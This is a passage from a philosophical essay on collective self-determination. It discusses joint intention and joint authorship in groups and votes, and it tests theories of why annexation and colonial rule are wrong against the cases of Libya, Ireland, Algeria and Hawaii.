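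His view also does little to explain self-determination. Colonial rule seems to be a serious wrong, and it is hard to explain a serious wrong as a wrong done to a being that matters much less than a person. If a country mattered only slightly in its own right, most of the objection to annexing it would still have to come from what annexation does to its people.

### Agents nobody needs to be self-governing, and communities that are not agents

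Schwartzman and Walt argue in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights* (2017) that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have moral status. On their view, we have to settle which groups have claims by moral argument, not by finding out whether they are agents. Agency is just as poor a guide to whether self-rule matters to a group's members.

A company that owns forty car parks can make consistent decisions through its board, honour its contracts, and be responsible for an unsafe stairwell. Suppose a larger firm buys it and starts setting its prices and budgets. The former shareholders are content with the money, and the attendants, whose pay and hours stay the same, hardly notice. There may have been practical reasons to leave the old managers in control, since they knew which car parks flood. Apart from those reasons, it is hard to find anyone for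 whom it was good that the company ran itself. An employee-owned company might be different, because its employees may care about running it themselves, although it is no more of an agent than the car park company.

The opposite case is a string of fishing villages around a bay, with no council, chief or agreed method of settling disputes. When fish become scarce, people talk on the quay and after church until most of the skippers agree to stay in harbour for a month. Different families take the lead in different years, and nobody checks whether this year's arrangement is consistent with the last. List would call this joint or collective action, in which only the individuals are agents.

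One year, a ministry in the capital sends an official to set the closed season. He consults biologists and chooses almost exactly the dates the villagers would have chosen. Many of them may still deeply resent the intervention, because arranging the fishing year had been up to them. We can't dismiss their resentment by pointing out that the villages never formed a group agent.

Having a committee that decides as one body might affect whether the villagers have a right as a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preda argues that only groups with collective decision procedures can hold rights as groups, because only they can act intentionally as groups. She relies on the theory that rights protect choices. On the rival theory that rights protect interests, the villagers could hold a right jointly without being organised. But they could care about arranging their own fishing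 year whichever theory is correct.

### Overruling a group that has no will

Separating agency from the value of self-rule faces a serious objection. Outsiders can overrule people only by setting aside something they have decided. If the villages cannot decide anything as a body, the official has not overruled them. He has only interfered with many individuals, some of whom wanted to fish that month and some of whom did not. People waiting at a bus stop, for example, have no collective self-rule to lose. So perhaps collective self-determination requires a group that can decide as a body, and the discursive dilemma shows what such a group has to be like.

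The objection is right about the bus stop, since people who merely share a language or a coastline do not govern themselves unless they also settle some things together. But the villagers did settle things together. The skippers had agreed to stay in harbour, each relying on the others to do the same, and in later years the official's orders replaced agreements they would otherwise have made. They did not need a permanent procedure or a consistent set of policies to make such agreements. Two friends carrying a sofa downstairs do not form a third agent either, but a neighbour who grabs one end and steers it into the wrong flat overrules them both.

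Making group agency a requirement would also favour rulers who repress people more thoroughly. An empire that overrode a working parliament would wrong the people that parliament represented. If the empire had already abolished the parliament, banned meetings and exiled the organisers, there might be no group will left to override. It would be strange if this made its later rule less objectionable. A defender of the requirement can say that destroying the parliament was itself the wrong, but this reply does not cover a people whose rulers never let them build one. Altman and Wellman can explain that case because they think people deserve respect for being able to run a state, but their explanation relies on that ability rather than on an existing group will.

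Overruling a group agent does not always wrong its members either. In the employee-owned company, the votes on the three conditions commit the company to giving up a pay rise, although every employee opposes giving it up. If the company's bank vetoed the decision, it would overrule a group agent, but the employees might simply be relieved. They might also object that they had agreed to settle the matter in this way and meant to stand by the result. That would be a good reason to complain, but it would rest on their agreement to act together, not on the company's having a will of its own. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains such shared intentions through the plans of the individuals involved, without adding a group mind.

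## A jazz quartet and the plans one person cannot carry out alone

A jazz quartet has spent three months preparing a tune for a festival. On the night, the sound engineer fears that they will spoil it, so he switches off their microphones and plays a recording by a better band. The audience hears beautiful music, as the quartet wanted, but the musicians also wanted to be the ones who played it. None of them could have played it alone, so each has lost a part in something the four of them were going to do together.

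Self-rule may matter to a group's members in the same way. An outsider who governs them as well as they would have governed themselves gives them the result they wanted, but stops them from achieving it together. The argument has six steps:

1. A person's life goes better, other things being equal, if she succeeds in her worthwhile aims.
2. Some worthwhile aims are aims that several people do something together.
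3. Such an aim succeeds only if those people's own joint intention brings the result about.
4. So an outsider who brings about the same result in their place defeats the aim.
5. Governing their common affairs is an aim of this kind for many members of many groups.
6. So rule by outsiders can make those members' lives go worse, even if the outsiders' decisions are just as good.

Only the individual members bear the loss, so the argument doesn't depend on the group having interests of its own. The argument also implies that self-rule has value apart from its effects, because succeeding in an aim is part of a good life, not just a cause of one.

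### Success in one's aims

The argument starts with Joseph Raz, who in *The role of well-being* (2004) describes well-being as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. As van Ackeren explains in *Putting the Central Conflict to Rest?* (2014), Raz thinks a goal contributes to someone's well-being because it is hers and matters to her, but only if it is valuable. Raz also thinks people can form goals only by drawing on practices their society already has. For example, nobody could aim at a good marriage in a society with no concept of marriage. On this view, many of the goals that shape a life involve other people from the start.

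The philosopher T. M. Scanlon credits Raz with the idea and explains why aims matter in a way that mere wishes do not. In Scanlon's lecture *The Status of Well-Being*, a man hopes a woman he admires will succeed, but has no other connection with her, and his life goes no better if she does. Most of us have no stake in the chemical composition of a distant star either, but an astronomer who has spent his life on a theory about it has a stake in it.

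Success can also depend on more than the result. One of Scanlon's examples is the aim of being a good son. If a man's sister visits their mother every week and signs his name on the flowers, the mother may be just as happy, but he has not been a good son. The third step of the argument makes the same claim about things we aim to do together.

Hedonists reject the first step because they think, as *The Elements of Well-Being* explains, that only how a life feels from the inside makes it go well or badly. If the engineer had also played the recording through the musicians' headphones, so that they went home believing they had played superbly, a hedonist would say they had lost nothing. Most people would not want to be those musicians, but a hedonist can accept that without changing her mind. She will have to look for the value of self-rule in how it feels to people.

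Friends who have planned for years to climb a mountain together seem to want more than to reach the summit. They would not welcome a helicopter ride there, although it would be less trouble. Commuters who share a car to save petrol, by contrast, act together only to get something they want anyway. The second step will look wrong to anyone who thinks people always act together for that reason.

The fifth step is more controversial because it concerns politics. Someone who shares Morris's willingness to trade democracy for better results may love playing in a band and still think that government only needs to work well, whichever competent people run it. Tesón could object that governing usually means forcing other people into one's plans, and that succeeding at this is no more worthwhile than succeeding as a bully. But the step claims only that many people reasonably aim to govern themselves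 together. The villagers who arranged their own fishing season had this aim, and they were not bullying anyone.

Altman and Wellman could accept every step of the argument and still find it too narrow. They think a foreign power that takes over a legitimate state wrongs all of that state's citizens, including those who never wanted any part in governing it.

### What makes an intention joint

The third step needs an account of joint intention, which Lovett and Zuehl adapt from Bratman. Several people have a joint intention to do something when they meet three conditions.

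| Condition | Two people painting a house | The quartet |
|---|---|---|
| Each member aims at their doing it together | Each wants the two of them to paint the house blue | Each wants the four of them to play the tune beautifully |
| Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible | One will paint the front and back, the other the sides | Each has a part, and the parts fit together |
| Members respond to one another | Neither will paint if the other is not going to | When the drummer changes tempo, the clarinettist does too |

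The third condition is that most members are disposed to carry out their plans if and only if they think enough other members will carry out theirs to make their own contribution useful. This condition distinguishes the two painters from neighbours who happen to paint adjoining walls in the same week. It also explains why the intention belongs to both painters, even though it is nothing beyond their attitudes. Neither painter needs to want to paint the house alone.

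Lovett and Zuehl call people joint authors of a result when they share these attitudes and the attitudes bring the result about in the normal way. The painters are joint authors of the house's colour, and the quartet would have been joint authors of the tune's beauty if the engineer had left the microphones on.

Bratman's own account, as Chapman (2021) sets it out in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*, also requires common knowledge, which means that everyone must know that the others share the intention, know that the others know it, and so on. Four musicians on a stage can meet this requirement, but Lovett and Zuehl think it is too demanding for large groups. They leave open what weaker requirement should replace it.

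It is puzzling how I can intend that *we* paint the house, because people normally intend only what they can settle, and I can't settle whether you will do your half. I might predict that you will, but if I only predict what you do, as I might predict the weather, I am hardly painting the house with you. Lovett and Zuehl's wording makes the puzzle less pressing, because each painter has to *aim* at the joint result but has to *plan* only her own contribution. People often aim at things that others will decide, as a barrister does when she aims at an acquittal that only the jury can deliver.

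### Causation, authenticity and options

A group's members are authors of a result only if their joint intention causes it, and being glad about the result is not enough. Lovett and Zuehl add that the intention must cause it in the right way. If somebody else keeps arranging the world so that the members' joint intentions come true, the results may not express those intentions. So a foreign governor who finds out what the people want and does it has not made them authors of his policy, and neither has one who does what they would have wanted with better information. Lovett and Zuehl use the point about better information to argue against replacing elections with a lottery for seats in parliament. Even if most citizens would have voted the same way as the lottery's winners after sitting in parliament and studying the question, their actual intentions have not influenced the law.

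If the people like a dictator but could not remove him, his power does not depend on their support, and they are authors of very little. In a small society whose elders rule only as long as everyone accepts them, the people are authors of the fact that the elders rule, but not of what the elders decide, unless they influence that too.

The intentions must also be authentic. A person whom others have manipulated into her convictions, or who feels alienated from her own choices, is badly placed to be the author of her life. But this does not justify an outsider taking over. Lovett and Zuehl draw a comparison with parents, who may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions even when those decisions do not really express who the children are.

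Finally, authors need adequate options, which means more than one option that is decent and options that are not too similar. Someone choosing among five hundred almost identical cereals has little authorship over her breakfast, and someone who must become an engineer or be shot has little over his career. Lovett and Zuehl judge similarity and decency by how the chooser sees the options.

A group, unlike an individual, can lack an option because its members have no way to coordinate on it. Lovett and Zuehl use the example of the conscripted labourers who built the Egyptian pyramids. Even if all of them wanted to build a pyramid together, and each had his task and relied on the others to do theirs, they were not its joint authors, because they had no way to agree on building a cube instead or going home to their farms. Any labourer who tried to organise the others would have faced execution.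 Similarly, privates in the American army that helped to liberate France may well have shared their generals' goal, but they could not have coordinated on invading Belgium instead, because a private who urges others to ignore orders faces a court martial. So a population can be enthusiastic about what its rulers are doing without ruling itself.

One of Lovett and Zuehl's examples bears directly on self-determination. The people of a country elect a right-wing party. Had they elected the Communists, a foreign power would have staged a coup and installed the right-wing party anyway. Lovett and Zuehl think the threat impairs the voters' authorship, even though the foreign power never has to do anything and the voters get the government they voted for.

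The requirement that a group have options is less obvious than the one about causation. If somebody had locked the doors of the festival hall, the quartet could not have left, but they would still have played the tune together. Whether options matter seems to depend on what the members aim to do. People who want to play a tune don't need alternatives, but people who want to *decide* what happens in their country do, because nobody decides a question that has only one permitted answer. Self-rule is an aim to decide, so Lovett and Zuehl are right to require options for it.

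### Seven votes to four

In a quartet, everyone can hear what each player contributes. Individual contributions are harder to see in a vote, because changing any one ballot usually doesn't change the result. This can make it seem that individual voters don't cause the outcome.

Suppose eleven members of the tennis club vote on the bar, and it wins seven to four. If any one of the seven had voted the other way, the bar would still have won six to five, so none of them was pivotal. But if only pivotal voters cause a decision, we get the implausible result that nobody caused this one.

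Lovett and Zuehl reply that a person can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without her. The motion needed only six of the seven votes it received, so seven different sets of six supporters could have carried it, each leaving out one person. Each supporter belongs to six of these sets, and her vote is indispensable in each of them because the other five could not have won. The four opponents belong to none of the sets, and neither does Martin, who had no vote. So we can tell who contributed and who did not, even though no single vote was decisive.

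A larger electorate does not weaken this reasoning. If six million people outvote four million, the smallest winning sets contain 5,000,001 voters, and each person on the winning side belongs to about five-sixths of those sets, compared with six-sevenths in the club.

The example shows only that a voter who is not pivotal can still be one of the causes of a decision. The fraction does not measure how much credit she deserves. If each of the seven could claim six-sevenths of the decision, they would have made six decisions between them. A unanimous vote would also lower each member's fraction to six-elevenths, though nobody would think that unanimity made her less of an author. Being one of the causes is also not enough to make someone an author of the decision. Someone who meant to vote against the bar and ticked the wrong box contributed to the result as much as anyone, but the result does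 not express any intention of his.

### Authorship without control

The philosopher Niko Kolodny and several other critics raise the stronger objection that even if every voter contributes, contributing is not enough for authorship. People value choosing their own careers and spouses partly because the choice is under their control, but no citizen controls what the state does. Kolodny would therefore deny that a joint intention can give each voter the kind of success described in the third step.

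Lovett and Zuehl accept that being the *sole* author of something requires control, and that the state's actions could not express every citizen's individual intentions at once. But they think people have a second kind of authorship when an outcome expresses an intention they share, and that this kind does not require any of them to control the outcome.

The quartet is weaker evidence for this than Lovett and Zuehl's larger examples, because each player has a good deal of control. The clarinettist can ruin the tune just by stopping. Their larger examples are a symphony orchestra that isn't too hierarchical and a business whose thousands of partners settle on a strategy together and carry it out. Hardly anyone in the hall would notice if one of the orchestra's sixteen second violinists stopped playing. Yet if she does play, it would be strange to say that she hasn't really performed the symphony,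 or that she should feel the same about it as somebody who listened from the balcony.

Kolodny could grant all this and object that taking part in something good is not the same as being in charge of one's life. To call what the violinist has autonomy, Lovett and Zuehl must also show that a will she shares with others belongs to her in the way her individual will does. That is open to doubt, and the orchestra example does not settle it. But the six-step argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that the violinist had a worthwhile aim and achieved it, and that a recording would have defeated that aim. So the reply to Kolodny succeeds as far as this argument is concerned, although it leaves open whether members who lose their self-rule have lost a kind of freedom or a different good.

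Critics have also suggested that if joint authorship is so valuable, there should be nothing wrong with a national vote on whom each person marries. Lovett and Zuehl reply that you would often lose the vote, and then you would not be an author of your marriage at all. They add that even when you won, you could easily have lost, and people want secure control over whom they marry, not just luck.

Both answers are sound, but they seem incomplete. If your fellow citizens were so considerate that they would always vote for the person you love, you would never lose, but you might still resent the ballot. The argument from aims explains why. Two people who marry want to choose each other themselves, so voters who make the choice for them defeat that aim, just as the engineer defeated the quartet's. The same argument supports leaving both couples and peoples alone, because it starts from what the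 people concerned are trying to do.

### Members who lose the vote

Ruth voted against the bar, so she is not one of its authors. Lovett and Zuehl accept this. On their view, people who win a vote have more self-rule than people who lose it, and a minority that always loses has relatively little. They see this as a strength of the theory, since it would be odd to tell a permanent minority that it governs itself as fully as everyone else.

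But people who lose a vote may still be authors of some of what their group does. They may have won in the past, and new governments mostly adjust old policies instead of starting again. People who disagree about a policy's details also often agree on its general shape. In Lovett and Zuehl's example, some British citizens want to spend £190 billion on the National Health Service and others want to spend £200 billion. They can all be authors of the health service's existence, even though they cannot all be authors of its budget. The losers may also share an intention about how to make decisions. That makes them authors of the fact that the group voted, though Lovett and Zuehl add that this falls far short of being authors of everything the group does.

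This gives Ruth a complaint against Martin, the outsider who would block the bar. She agrees with him about the bar, but she may also want the members to run their own clubhouse, an aim she shares with the people who outvoted her. If Martin overrules them, she gets the result she voted for, but he defeats that shared aim. She could reasonably tell him to mind his own business. But the argument gives her no complaint if she never cared who runs the clubhouse.

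Chapman compares outvoted citizens with a football team that loses a match. The players intended to play football with their opponents, but it would be absurd to say they intended the goals they let in. Chapman adds that by agreeing to play, the team allowed for those goals. Citizens who intend to govern together likewise allow for whatever policy wins, even one they find repugnant, so they can't disclaim all responsibility for it.

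Losers may still be ruled against their will, as Ruth is by the majority when it comes to the bar. Theorists of democracy have long hoped to show otherwise, but Estlund calls this hope a sort of Holy Grail and doubts that anyone will fulfill it. He points out that a right to obey only one's own will would be a right against democracy. Lovett and Zuehl can agree, because they present self-rule as something good to have and do not need it to cancel what is bad about coercion.

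### Gilbert's alternative

Lovett and Zuehl say that their theory could use another account of joint intention, but the choice affects Ruth's case. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people act together when they are jointly committed, meaning they have committed themselves as a body and none of them can cancel the commitment alone. On this account, people can share an intention that some of them do not personally have. If the club's members, Ruth included, are jointly committed to acting on the result of the vote, then they share the intention to open the bar, and Ruth would be a joint author of it even though she voted against it.

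That would make it very easy to count outvoted members as joint authors. But it would also give up what made joint authorship attractive, because the bar still does not express anything Ruth herself is trying to do. Lovett and Zuehl objected that a group agent's will is too distant from each citizen's own, and they could make the same objection here. Success in an aim Ruth does not have would not make her life go better either. Bratman's account therefore better explains what self-rule gives to members.

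Gilbert explains better than Bratman what members owe one another. If the drummer walks off in the middle of the tune, the others can rebuke him for abandoning something he had no right to abandon on his own. On Bratman's account, the joint intention has ended, and a complaint against the drummer needs some further basis, such as the hopes he encouraged. But in Chapman's view, Gilbert's explanation requires a more voluntary commitment than most citizens have ever made. People born into a state can intend to take part in governing it even if they have no good alternative, and Chapman prefers Bratman's account partly because it can include them.

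### Deep disagreement and smaller communities

If losers have less self-rule than winners, a society that disagrees about almost everything has less than one that agrees. Lovett and Zuehl accept this too, and infer that smaller communities are often better placed to rule themselves, since any disagreement in a town is also a disagreement in the country that contains it. They see self-rule as a reason to draw boundaries around people who tend to agree.

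Lovett and Zuehl welcome this result, which fits the common view that local questions belong to local people. But suppose the members who wanted a bar made Ruth so unhappy that she resigned. The club would have less disagreement, and the remaining members would have authored more of what it did. We could condemn the way Ruth was treated as unfair, but if we counted only the remaining members' self-rule, we would have to call her departure an improvement. So self-rule is at most one of several values that should guide how we draw boundaries, and Lovett and Zuehl treat equality as a separate value.

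Another way to deal with disagreement is to look for agreement at a deeper level. *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld, 2019) also starts from Bratman, but connects citizens' autonomy with John Rawls's idea of public reasoning, in which citizens justify laws to one another as equals. Neufeld argues that citizens achieve full political autonomy as members of a "civic people" that reasons in this way. He asks more of the winners of a vote than Lovett and Zuehl do, because the winners must also justify the law to the people they outvoted.

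### Members who take no part

People who ignore politics miss out on joint authorship, according to Lovett and Zuehl. Scanlon's account of well-being has a similar consequence, because it includes only the aims a person actually has, not every aim she would have good reason to adopt. A villager who never cared who set the fishing season lost nothing of this kind when the ministry took over. Chapman accepts that every large democracy contains people who feel alienated from or even hostile to it, and concludes that none fully lives up to the ideal.

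A member can also take part without achieving much. In *Voter Motivation*, Lovett (2022) distinguishes voting for policies, for whoever seems likely to perform well in office, and for a candidate from or linked to one's own social group. Policy voters can share authorship of both policies and their outcomes. Voters who only want a stronger economy can share authorship of the recovery but not of the laws that produced it. Group voters mainly share authorship of having one of their own in office.

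The evidence Lovett reviews suggests that Americans rarely vote on policy. Fewer than a fifth of American voters mention any policy when researchers ask what they like about the candidates, and many change their opinions from one survey to the next. To show that knowledge also matters, Lovett imagines voters in 1932 who wanted the New Deal but were unsure whether Roosevelt or Hoover was offering it. If they guessed correctly, the policy matched what they wanted but hardly expressed their intention. Lovett's *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* adds that voters often take their opinions from politicians, which casts doubt on whether their intentions are authentic. In *Democratic Failures and the Ethics of Democracy*, Lovett argues that the United States has failed to give its citizens self-rule.

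If so, a foreign power that took over a country of badly informed voters would destroy less self-rule than we might have expected. This is awkward because annexing such a country does not seem much more acceptable than annexing one whose voters are well informed. Part of the answer is that people, like grown-up children, can have a claim to run their own affairs even when they are using the opportunity poorly. Outsiders would also be taking away their chance to do better later. But both replies rely on the value of having an opportunity, whereas the argument began with the value of succeeding in an aim.

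Group voting may also be worth more here than Lovett's ranking suggests. It does little to give citizens authorship of their laws, but millions of people share the aim that "one of us should govern", and foreign rule defeats exactly that aim. This doesn't show that the aim is worthwhile, and people who vote only to raise their own group above its rivals do not make a good case for it.

### Three hundred million authors

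The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant thought that in a large modern state a citizen's influence is "lost in the multitude". With one vote among 300 million, she may technically be an author of the law, but her share looks too small to care about.

Lovett and Zuehl think this objection wrongly assumes that a person's authorship is proportional to her individual influence. If an outcome expresses an intention she shares with others, her authorship depends on how much influence the shared intention had, which may be a great deal because millions of people shared it. Her own contribution must be more than zero, but it can be tiny, like that of a single atom in a brick that breaks a window.

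Individual contributions probably matter more than this. Scanlon discusses a man who founds a political movement, gives it years of his life and later joins its opponents. Scanlon thinks that how much each movement's success improves the man's life depends partly on how much time and effort he gave it and partly on how much he contributed. Similarly, a woman might campaign for ten years for a public pension, while a neighbour who shares her aim only votes for it. If the pension becomes law, their joint intention has the same influence on the law whichever of them we consider, so Lovett and Zuehl's reply seems to make them equally its authors. But the pension is surely a much bigger success in the campaigner's life than in the neighbour's.

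So an ordinary member probably gains less from self-rule in a larger group, though they may still gain something. Small gains can still support a strong claim. On Raz's account of collective rights, the interests of many people can together justify a duty that one person's interest could not, and in a large country a great many people have an interest in self-rule.

Large groups also cannot improvise together as a quartet does. They need constitutions, officials and plans that most members did not make. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro therefore proposes weaker conditions for what he calls massively shared agency. On Chapman's account of these conditions, most members must follow their parts of a shared plan and settle conflicts openly and peacefully, but they need not care about the plan's goal. The conditions fit a supply chain, in which a warehouse worker packs boxes for the wages.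 Chapman thinks they are too weak for democracy, because citizens who did not care whether they governed themselves would hardly be governing themselves. They are also too weak for the argument from aims, because the worker has no aim that would fail if a machine packed the boxes.

In *The Authorship Principle*, Reiter also understands democracy as collective authorship, but concludes that elected representatives prevent this by separating citizens from the power to make laws. Lovett and Zuehl think representatives can carry out citizens' joint intentions if voters choose people who share their views or remove those who depart from them. Their answer is convincing for broad policies that voters had in mind, like the pension, but less so for the thousands of laws that no voter has heard of.

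Lovett and Zuehl's reply about size may also create a problem for defenders of self-determination. If sharing an intention with more people does not dilute authorship, a small country's citizens might lose little when a large neighbour absorbs them and gives them all the vote. Lovett and Zuehl can partly answer this by saying that it matters more to Californians to decide California's policies than to help decide those of Massachusetts, so a share in other people's affairs is poor compensation for losing control of one's own. But this assumes that we already know which affairs are a group's own, and a neighbour that wants to absorb a country will usually dispute that.

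## Annexation with equal votes in Libya, Ireland, Algeria and Hawaii

Stilz imagines a case of annexation to find out what was wrong with colonial rule. In 2011 Libyans rose against the dictator Muammar Qaddafi, and France supported the revolt. In the example, France instead overthrows Qaddafi itself, occupies Libya and annexes it, much as it annexed Algeria in 1830. France then governs Libya justly, and Libyans have the same votes and other rights as everyone else in a larger French republic.

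Stilz thinks France's annexation of Libya would be wrong, and that the usual complaints about colonialism can't explain why. Qaddafi was threatening atrocities, so outsiders arguably had a right to intervene. France would not be overthrowing a democracy, and after the annexation everyone would have a vote and nobody would be oppressed. If Libyans still have a complaint, it must be about losing the chance to run a country of their own.

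### Bad government

The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats self-determination as a remedy for serious injustice. On his theory, as Stilz sets it out, a state may rule a population if it does a credible job of protecting people's most basic human rights and respects those rights when it governs. These rights include life, subsistence, due process, and freedom of religion, expression and association. Nobody can claim independence from a state that meets this standard, but people can claim it from a state that persists in genocide or massive violations of basic rights.

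The theory easily explains why the Congo Free State had to end. King Leopold of Belgium owned the territory privately until 1908. His officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died. But the theory gives no claim to people whose colonial rulers have reformed and now protect their basic rights, or to Libyans under a just French government.

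Buchanan also holds that a state is illegitimate if it came into being by unjustly destroying or displacing a legitimate one. This rule would protect Canada from annexation by the United States, but it doesn't protect Libya, because Qaddafi's state was not legitimate by Buchanan's standard. It also offers little protection to most former colonies, because Buchanan suggests ignoring seizures from before 1945, and few precolonial governments protected rights in the way he requires. Stilz adds that it is unclear why Buchanan needs the rule. If states matter only because they protect rights, replacing one competent protector with another should not matter much.

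Some people accept that conclusion. Cato Unbound's *Foreign Rule and Colonial Fictions* (2017) argues that libertarians should care whether publicly announced laws bind everyone equally and protect their rights, not whether the rulers are foreign. The Libyan case can't refute people who hold this view, because they will say that France did nothing wrong by staying.

Buchanan has a more practical reason to keep the list of grievances short. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, reports that Buchanan considered adding the grievances of groups that always lose on fundamental questions of value and of groups that the state systematically exploits. He decided not to make them grounds for a legal right to secede because there are no agreed international standards for judging such complaints. That is a sensible worry about international law, but it leaves open whether people in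 these groups, or in an annexed Libya, have a moral complaint that courts would handle badly.

### Lack of a vote

Perhaps colonial rule was wrong because its subjects could not vote. Stilz finds this explanation in arguments that connect the vote with equal status. Jeremy Waldron thinks we should treat each person as a "particular intelligence" whose view of justice deserves consideration. Charles Beitz thinks citizens have an interest in being publicly recognized as equals. Thomas Christiano thinks people must be able to see that they are treated justly, and that those whose opinions are given no weight may reasonably suspect that their interests don't count equally.

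These arguments explain what was wrong with British rule in India in the 1890s, whether or not an independent India would have protected rights better. Indians had some representation on local and provincial councils, but India had no national democratic legislature. The arguments don't explain the Libyan case, in which everyone has an equal vote.

A democrat could object that nobody voted for the annexation itself. So suppose that France first holds a single referendum across both countries, and a majority made up almost entirely of French voters approves. Everyone has then had a vote on the annexation too. Replying that Libyans should have voted separately assumes that they already have a claim, as a group, to decide the matter, because an individual's right to an equal vote does not determine whom she should vote with.

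The size of the electorate doesn't do much to support a democrat's objection either. A Libyan would share power with about 72 million other voters instead of 6 million, but her chance of deciding an election is tiny in both cases. A better argument is that Libyans would be a permanent minority, and that people who always lose are only formally equal. This may well be true, but it makes the objection depend on how the French happen to vote. If the French wanted the same policies as the Libyans, the Libyans would never lose, and the democrat would have no objection left.

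Waldron does not rely on voting alone. As Miller explains, he also thinks the people of each territory have a right to work out their own laws, and that an empire that does this for them fails to respect their perspective. Miller asks how Waldron knows that Mozambique was a territory of its own and not a district of Portugal. The sea between them is not enough to make Mozambique a separate territory, since Athens governs Crete and Madrid governs Lanzarote. It is also unclear why Mozambicans should all share one perspective, or why a local majority that dominates a minority respects that minority more than an empire would.

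### Takers and makers

In her own explanation, Stilz distinguishes two interests that people have in their political institutions. As "takers" they have an interest in what the institutions provide, such as security and fair courts. As "makers" they have an interest in creating and sustaining those institutions themselves. Buchanan considers people only as takers. Democrats also consider them as makers, but think they do their making by voting, while Stilz thinks people make a state mostly in other ways.

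A state works only if ordinary people keep it going by paying taxes, obeying most laws without being forced to, and telling the police what they saw. A woman's ownership of her house depends on other people generally recognising it. Stilz calls this a joint activity, a concept she takes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. On his account, a person has a participatory intention when she thinks of herself as doing something because a group she belongs to is doing something together. People form a group when they are aware of one another's intentions and those intentions fit together well enough for them to act on a common goal. A taxpayer can have a participatory intention without approving of everything the government buys.

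People also pay taxes because they are afraid of prison, so the mere fact that they cooperate does not show that the state expresses their will. Stilz therefore sets two conditions that a state must meet for its citizens to be willing partners in it:

- **Minimal justice.** The state protects everyone's basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the ability to form and express political opinions.
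- **Subjective legitimacy.** Citizens, by and large, actually affirm their political cooperation under these conditions.

This is the associative view. A government that meets only the first condition may be good for its subjects as takers, but it is still an alien imposition on them. Stilz links the two conditions to Hegel's view that freedom has an objective side, which good institutions secure, and a subjective side, which people have only if they experience those institutions as their own.

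A state whose citizens affirm it can be more stable and less repressive. Stilz thinks affirmation also has intrinsic value, because citizens who affirm their state can see it as something they made together. Albert Einstein is supposed to have said that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with this attitude would not care if an equally just foreign power took over. A tourist in Brazil is in the same position. She needs some system of law to know what belongs to whom, but if Argentina annexed the country, Argentine law would serve her just as well. A Brazilian who values what she and her fellow citizens have built would care about the annexation, even if Argentine law were just as good.

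Stilz admits that if most people were like Einstein, the objection to a just empire would be much weaker. She doubts they are, and predicts that most citizens would protest strongly if a benevolent neighbour annexed their country. People don't have to be politically active to feel this way. Stilz skips college-wide faculty meetings and can't name all the deans, but she would be upset if the university merged with another, even if her terms of employment stayed the same.

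People can also value a joint activity whose results they dislike. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants the department to decide together. If the dean overruled them and appointed the candidate Stilz preferred, she would feel disrespected. Ruth, who voted against the tennis club's bar, would be in the same position if an outsider blocked it. On Lovett and Zuehl's theory of joint authorship, Ruth has less self-rule than the members who won, but on the associative view she can be as much a maker as they are, provided she affirms the club's way of deciding things.

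The example of the dean is slightly weaker than it looks. Departments usually have an understanding with their university that they choose their own colleagues, so a dean who overrules them breaks a rule, and that alone could explain the resentment. To isolate the interest in making, we would have to imagine a university where deans had always chosen the staff. Many professors there would probably still want to choose their own colleagues, but they would be asking for a change and could hardly say that the dean had insulted them.

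The associative view gives the right answer about Libya if Libyans do not affirm French rule, because France then fails the second condition, however well it governs. But it is harder to say what Libyans had built together that France took away. Qaddafi's state did not protect basic rights, so on Stilz's theory no support for it was authentic. She can point to the revolutionary movement, because a group can qualify as a people either by running a state or by building a broadly representative liberation movement. If France had arrived before anyone could organise such a movement, French rule would still be wrong on the associative view, but Libyans could not yet be counted as a people with a claim to their own state.

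### Ireland and Algeria

Stilz thinks history confirms that votes are not enough. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom from 1801 until most of it became independent in 1922, and it elected members of the House of Commons throughout. Miller points out that Ireland had 105 of the 707 seats in 1918, and that every region of England was also in a minority there. Yet in the election that December, Sinn Féin, whose members refused to sit in the British parliament, won 73 of the Irish seats.

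A defender of Buchanan could reply that Ireland's grievance was bad government. British policy in the nineteenth century was severely unjust and at its worst led to mass starvation. But by 1916, as Miller notes, Irish republicans probably could not have shown that Britain was persistently violating their human rights. If their claim to independence was still valid, it must have rested on past injustices or on something other than human rights violations.

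Stilz thinks the past matters because it gives people good reason not to affirm a state that now treats them well. She compares them to the wife of a former alcoholic. He may be sober, loving and sincerely sorry, but if she can no longer value the marriage, we can understand why she wants to end it. Stilz calls this a warranted failure of subjective legitimacy, and thinks it gives a group a particularly strong claim.

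Algeria is her other example of a colony whose people received the vote and still wanted to leave. France extended full citizenship, including the vote, to all adult men and women there in the 1950s. But equal voting came only in 1958, four years into a war of independence and after more than a century in which France had governed most Algerians as inferiors. The case shows that a vote can come too late to win people over, but not that Algerians would have rejected equal membership if it had been offered from the beginning, as in the imagined Libyan case.

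Ireland and Algeria are therefore imperfect tests, because people in both countries had past injuries to resent as well as foreign rule. A defender of equal votes can say that those injuries justified independence there. The Libyan case avoids this problem because France has no such record in Libya, but for the same reason we have to rely on our intuitions about an annexation that never happened.

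### Hawaii

Stilz uses Hawaii to show that conquest does not always leave people alienated. In 1893 a group of American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy and imprisoned the queen, and five years later the United States annexed the islands. A nationalist movement pressed for the monarchy's return in the early 1900s. But the planters lost their political power, discrimination against Hawaiians gradually declined, and voters eventually approved statehood by an overwhelming majority. Stilz concludes that any reason to restore independence no longer held, because the government had become just and was widely affirmed.

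She dates the vote to 1954 and says 93 percent were in favour, but it took place on 27 June 1959, as Eisenhower (1959) confirms in *Proclamation 3309*. Young (2016), in *Statehood*, gives the result as 132,773 votes to 7,971, or 94.3 percent in favour.

The choice on the ballot matters more than these corrections. Voters voted yes or no on whether Hawaii should immediately become a state. EBSCO's *Hawaii statehood* explains that a no vote implied staying a territory, and that voters could not choose independence or free association with the United States. Statehood Hawaii, a website critical of the official history, points out that in 1953 the United Nations had listed a choice "between several possibilities including independence" among the signs that a territory governs itself. The UN nevertheless accepted the result and stopped treating Hawaii as a non-self-governing territory.

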